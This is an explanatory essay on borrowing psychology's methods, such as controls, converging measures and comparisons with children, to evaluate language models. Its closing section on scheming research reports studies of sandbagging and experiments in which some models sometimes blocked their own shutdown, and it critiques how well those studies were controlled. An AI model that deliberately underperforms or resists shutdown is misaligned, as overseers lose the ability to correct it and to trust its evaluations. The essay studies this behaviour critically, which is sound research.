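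Andrew Lampinen repeated the test on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, with a few example sentences of similar structure in the prompt. Its performance improved dramatically and exceeded that of people. The examples may have taught the model the pattern it was supposed to know already, but the people's practice trials could have done the same for them. Lampinen also argued, more speculatively, that people began the experiment at chance and improved as they went. Millière and Rathkopf add that the models did well on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced, so they were not simply copying examples of what people could do.

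More time to work can also help a model. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, may fail a problem when allowed only a few steps but solve it when allowed more. Failure under the tighter limit is therefore poor evidence about what the model can do.

### Right answers and right rules

Each test has its own weaknesses, so psychologists look for converging measures, which are different kinds of evidence about the same construct. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, used two measures on ConceptARC. This is a set of 480 grid puzzles built around simple concepts such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it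 to a new grid.

Three reasoning models had to give both the finished grid and the rule in words. The researchers judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, fit the examples in some unintended way or was wrong. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This gave the right grid only because the models received the puzzles as text, with a number for each colour.

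The table gives percentages for models that could also run code. The second column covers only puzzles where the model got the grid right, and the last column covers all puzzles.

| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule, if grid right | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

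People, who saw images, got 73% of the grids right, slightly fewer than o3 did with text. When they were right and gave a rule that the researchers could classify, it was the intended rule 91% of the time. This excludes about 19% of their correct answers, for which the rule was missing or unclear. If none of those answers came from the intended rule, the figure would be 74%, close to the models' results. That is unlikely, but the unclassified answers make the size of the human advantage uncertain. Beger and colleagues also concede that people might take similar shortcuts if they saw numbers instead of colours.

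With images, the models produced the intended rule more often than the correct grid. They often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, and these visual errors appeared in about half of o3's answers and more than three quarters of Gemini's. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract when they worked from text and understated it when they worked from images. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) separated finding the rule from applying it on the related ARC puzzles, and found that images helped models with the first step and text helped with the second.

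A model's explanation may be untrue, so Beger and colleagues checked whether the rules matched the grids, including the wrong grids. They matched in more than 90% of the cases examined, which makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that the rules describe how the models worked. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better on both measures.

### Evidence from a model's internal states

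Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions did, and the model answered "yes" every time. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, the probe would rank the valid one higher about 96% of the time, even for forms of argument it wasn't trained on.

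Most of this information had reached the model's output. The model scored "yes" above "no" in every case, but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, the margin would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. Subtracting a fixed number from the margin raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

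Sampling more answers from a model does not always reveal what it knows. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, although a score based on its internal states ranked that answer above every wrong candidate.

Probes can mislead too, because information can be present in a model without affecting what it does. Changing the internal states and observing the result is a stronger test. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 17 models false-belief stories and matched true-belief ones. Asking where a character "thinks" an object is, instead of where the character goes to get it, improved answers about false beliefs but worsened answers about true ones. Seeing these opposite effects required both sets of stories. The researchers then isolated a pattern of internal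 activity associated with "think", used it to steer a model, and concluded that this pattern was driving the answers.

### Whether task demands can excuse any failure

Someone determined to defend a model can always blame its failures on the test. Millière and Rathkopf offer two conditions that limit this: the task demand must make performance worse, and it must be conceptually separate from the ability in question. Researchers can test the first condition with an experiment, but the second takes judgement. People can reasonably disagree about it, as they do about whether counting is part of solving a letter-string analogy.

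Blaming a failure on task demands is testable only if the explanation predicts which change will restore success. If infants fail to search for a toy because they forget it, they should do better when they can reach for it immediately. If they cannot coordinate the movements, a shorter wait should not help, but a test that only requires looking should. Pasternak's random symbols tested the explanation in this way, because it would have counted against the explanation if they had hurt performance equally under both methods.

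The change must also not supply the missing ability. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that the base version of a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.09 on stories about what one character believes about another's false belief, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.94. That training may have helped the model express something it could already compute, or it may have taught it to do the task. It is unclear from the scores alone which happened, so the study does not treat the base model's failure as proof that the ability was absent.

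Villuri and colleagues predict that if a model's own margin between "yes" and "no" separates correct statements from incorrect ones, shifting the threshold should repair its answers. If only a probe of the model's internal states can separate them, that repair should fail, and researchers would need to use those states instead. If neither can, these methods have no hidden answer to recover. They found an example of this last case when they described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether a stated final position was correct. On long paths, the margin ranked pairs correctly about 54% of the time and the probe 58%, where guessing would give 50%. A more complex probe might still find something, but on this evidence the model failed because it had not computed the ant's position.

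## How evaluators have used the advice

Researchers who cite Frank's comment have mostly used it to write guidelines for testing language models or to compare models with children. Others arrived at similar guidelines from different research. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) starts from research on animals and does not cite Frank, while a group at the UK AI Security Institute started from failed attempts to teach language to apes. Much of the advice is ordinary good practice in experimental psychology, so a careful control in a recent study is not evidence that the idea came from Frank.

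### Two sets of guidelines

In the 2023 preprint on cognitive evaluations, Ivanova cites Frank's comment as related work and offers ten do's and don'ts. Many of them overlap with Frank's rules, such as designing controls and asking what the model might have seen in training. Ivanova adds practical advice on writing test items, drawn partly from the history of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense proposed in 2012. In one pair of items, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small in one item and too large in the other, and the solver has to say what "it" refers to. Changing one word changes the answer, so each item acts as a control for the other. Ivanova published a different set of guidelines in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

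By 2020, models scored over 90%, but flaws in the test had helped them. More than 10% of the original items could be solved by simple word associations. Other researchers then cut off the first half of each sentence, leaving only "because it's too large". Nobody could tell from this whether the trophy or the suitcase was too large, yet models still scored above chance. Evaluators could run the same check on many multiple-choice tests by removing the information needed to answer and seeing whether the model still does well.

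Writing more items doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Online workers wrote thousands of items for a successor, WinoGrande, but some contained typos or assumed, for example, that someone good at maths must be a professor. Ivanova also warns against letting language models write items or score answers without careful checks. A model may write items that resemble its training data, and its scoring may be least reliable on the items that are hardest for models.

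In her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell credits Frank for the framing and sets out six principles. Three of them (controls, new variations, and competence versus performance) largely repeat earlier advice. The other three are that researchers should notice their own tendency to see human traits in machines, be curious about how a system gets its answers, and study errors and publish negative results. As an example of what errors can reveal, Mitchell describes a study in which GPT-4 made more mistakes on a task whose correct answer was an unlikely piece of text than on an equivalent task with a likelier answer.

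Mitchell also blames the culture of AI conferences, where reviewers often reject follow-up studies as "incremental". This is the essay's most useful addition, because a researcher could follow all of Ivanova's advice and still work in a field where people rarely repeat each other's experiments.

### Models and children on the same tasks

*Comparing Machines and Children*, an early study, is now mainly of historical interest. Kosoy and colleagues turned twelve classic experiments into text, ran each one ten times on Google's LaMDA, and scored the answers from 0 to 5 against published findings about children. LaMDA got a zero if it failed a control question. In pilot work, it had cited papers about "blickets", a word psychologists invented to be unfamiliar to children, so the researchers changed the word to "zerpdas".

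LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral understanding, 2.91 on perception, 2.86 on theory of mind and 1.34 on causal reasoning. The researchers suggested that children might learn about the social world through language but need to explore the physical world to learn about causes. However, LaMDA's only perfect score was for preferring helpers to hinderers, which the 37-laboratory study later failed to find in infants. LaMDA's answers may therefore reflect what people write about helpers rather than how infants behave.

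*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes Frank, had much better data, with 309,108 responses from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. It tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The six tasks covered vocabulary, sentence understanding, maths, theory of mind, mental rotation (recognising a shape after turning it) and matrix reasoning (completing a pattern of images).

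The children did not all see the same questions, because the test adapted to each child. To compare them, the researchers used a statistical model that, in its basic form, gives the probability of a correct answer as

*e*^(*θ* − *δ*) / (1 + *e*^(*θ* − *δ*))

where *θ* is the child's ability and *δ* is the item's difficulty. A child whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one unit more ability raises this to 73%. The researchers could then estimate how children would have done on items they never saw.

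The models tested, which included GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, did fairly well on maths and the two language tasks but poorly on matrix reasoning, and all of them were near chance on mental rotation. Newer models may do better. Tasks that were hard for children tended to be hard for the larger models too, although the match was weaker than between two random groups of children. Within a task, the correlation between item difficulty for children and for models was usually positive but small.

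The researchers also compared wrong answers. If children choose option *i* with probability *dᵢ* and a model chooses it with probability *mᵢ*, the distance between them is

Σ *dᵢ* ln(*dᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

which is zero when they choose in the same proportions. On maths, sentence understanding and theory of mind, small models were closest to less able children, and large models to more able ones. This is suggestive, but the measure is fragile when a model answers each item only about ten times, as many did here. It becomes infinite if the model never picks an option that some children pick, so the researchers added 10⁻¹² to every proportion. Suppose 10% of children pick a particular wrong answer. A model with exactly the same tendency would miss that answer in all ten runs about 35% of the time, which would add about 2.5 to the distance. By comparison, if children split 70/10/10/10 over four options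 and a model splits 40/20/20/20, the whole distance is only about 0.18.

The prompt also affected scores. One small model's vocabulary score ranged from 48% to 84% depending on the instructions, and a prompt that improved one model's matrix reasoning score lowered the score of a smaller model from the same family. Tan and colleagues therefore chose a simple prompt that worked acceptably for all the models.

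*Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (Vázquez Martínez and Yang, 2026) compared 45 models with young children on their use of "the" and "a". Two models matched the children on both benchmarks, but one was trained on 100 million words and the other on 30 billion, whereas the children had heard an estimated 10 to 20 million.

### Checking the official answers with people

Many tests of "human-like" ability include no data from people. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) cite both Frank and Ivanova in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks and gave them to 117 participants, who agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions but only 45% on a test of whether remarks are supportive, where guessing would give 50%. One remark in that test, "There's nothing wrong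 with the quotations or discussing her art", is officially labelled "unsupportive", but participants rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average.

A model with a perfect score on the supportiveness test would therefore disagree with people more than half the time. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective topics such as humour and morality, so the 69.7% does not mean that about 30% of all benchmark labels are wrong. They also had people rate each option on a sliding scale, and many confidently gave intermediate ratings, which a yes-or-no label cannot represent.

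For such questions, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the spread of the model's answers with the spread of people's answers. They distinguish human-like ability, which includes human patterns of error and uncertainty, from human-level ability, which means doing as well as people. In a maths test, the correct answer doesn't depend on how many people get it right, so human data can show how hard the test is but should not replace the answer key. Collecting human data also takes time and money, especially when each person gives several ratings per item.

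### Whether a test works for a new kind of subject

A test that works for children may measure something else in a model. Voudouris and colleagues give an example from research on dogs. In one test of object permanence, an experimenter hides a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the treat, and researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container distracted them, and several other measures now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

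Language models have their own version of this problem. They read text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. This makes a sum such as 100100100 + 999999 harder, because the chunks may not line up with the digits to be added. Models do much better when researchers reduce this mismatch. If a child got the sum wrong, a teacher might reasonably suspect trouble with carrying, but a model could give the same wrong answer because of how the text was split.

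Success on one test may not transfer to other tasks either. Ying and colleagues point out that psychologists designed the standard false-belief test to detect a milestone in children's development, not to measure the whole of theory of mind. A review they cite counted 220 tasks and measures of theory of mind. When a child passes the false-belief test, psychologists can draw on decades of research about what else such children can usually do. They have no comparable knowledge about models, whose training data may also include the test.

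The results from LEVANTE-bench give the objection some support. Children and models differed in what they found hard.

| Task | Children | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Multiplication and fractions were hard | Counting objects in pictures was hardest |
| Theory of mind | Questions about facts, emotions and false beliefs differed in difficulty | The three kinds were about equally difficult |
| Mental rotation | Flat shapes were easier than solid ones | Solid shapes were easier than flat ones |

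The last row is weak evidence because the models scored close to chance on that task. Still, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the items may work differently for models and people, especially in reasoning tasks.

Researchers have to show that a test is valid for each new kind of subject, as they did with dogs. For a model, that would mean checking for obstacles such as tokenization and seeing whether different tests of the same ability agree. Ying and colleagues also want researchers to test whether the components of an ability relate to each other in models as they do in people. They consider it an open question whether theories of human abilities apply to AI systems at all.

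This objection weakens claims about a model's "mental age" more than it weakens Frank's methods. Saying that a model performs like a six-year-old assumes that the test measures the same thing in both. A control condition doesn't need that assumption because it compares the model with itself. But choosing a good control still takes knowledge of how the model works, since a psychologist who had never heard of tokens would be unlikely to control for them.

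### General benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences to find out how often developers of ordinary AI benchmarks follow practices like these. Most of the benchmarks dated from the few years up to 2024.

| What the developers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
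| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The low figure for statistics is striking because the remedy is often as simple as running a model several times and reporting the spread, which requires no new theory or human participants. The 53.4% includes developers who merely suggested that their design captured users' needs better, so a stricter count would be lower. These figures are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference, and it was done too early to show any effect of the 2025 guidelines.

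Bean and colleagues give an example of how a test borrowed from humans can mislead evaluators. AIME is a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME would not predict how well the model handles the same kinds of problem with larger numbers.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a more demanding standard in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide intelligence into ten faculties, such as attention, memory and social cognition, and call for several tasks in different formats for each one, with private test items and independent checks of the results. They would also give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report what percentage of them the system outperforms.

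This follows much of what Frank and Ivanova asked for, with adults in place of children. However, the list of requirements includes tasks that isolate an ability but doesn't mention matched control conditions. Burnell and colleagues also chose to measure what a system can do rather than how it does it. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but a system that relied on a shortcut would get full credit if the shortcut also worked on the private items. The framework is still largely a plan. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate, with large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

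### Research on scheming

Controls also matter in safety research. An AI system is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had measured how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting his signs.

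Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing or inadequate controls, unclear theories, and language that assumes human-like intentions. In one study of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics. The models did so, and they gave more right answers in the control condition, where they were told to answer correctly. This comparison does not show whether a model is hiding its abilities for its own ends or following instructions.

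Summerfield and colleagues also discuss experiments in which a model receives conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to let itself be shut down. Some models sometimes blocked the shutdown. They suggest testing the same kind of conflict in a harmless story, where a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, the original result may reflect a general difficulty with conflicting instructions rather than a drive to stay switched on.

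Knowing which explanation is correct would be useful, because the two predict trouble in different situations and call for different remedies. But a system that sometimes blocks its own shutdown is unsafe whatever the reason. A single transcript showing that a model can deceive someone in a particular setting may justify a warning, but it doesn't show how often the model would do so in ordinary use.

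Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence about scheming because they take the risk seriously, and they do not claim that it is impossible or even unlikely in future systems. They also found that practice was improving by mid-2025, with more papers using controls and reporting statistics, and some researchers registering parts of their analysis in advance.

### Whether careful studies come too late

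Mitchell thinks that testing models on new variations of a task is also becoming more common, but that sustained attempts to overturn a published result remain rare. Mitchell reports that critics of AI are told their negative results are not worth publishing because the models are improving so fast, which may be one reason such attempts are rare.

The complaint has some merit, because a model's failure is weak evidence of what a model two years newer can do. The version of LaMDA that Kosoy and colleagues tested was no longer the latest when they reported their results. By contrast, infants presumably changed little in the 17 years before the hill experiment was replicated on a large scale.

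Findings about a test stay useful longer than findings about a model. If a model can beat chance on the Winograd items with half of each sentence removed, a later model's score of 95% on the full sentences should be checked for the same problem. Researchers can also rerun a well-designed test on each new model, which takes far less work than designing it. However, it is difficult to keep the items out of training data. The LEVANTE-bench items are public online, so new models may have trained on them. Bean and colleagues recommend holding some items back and point to tests that generate new items automatically.

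Ivanova suggests that scientific studies of how models think should favour open models, but that tests of closed commercial models can still answer practical questions, such as which tasks people can safely use them for.
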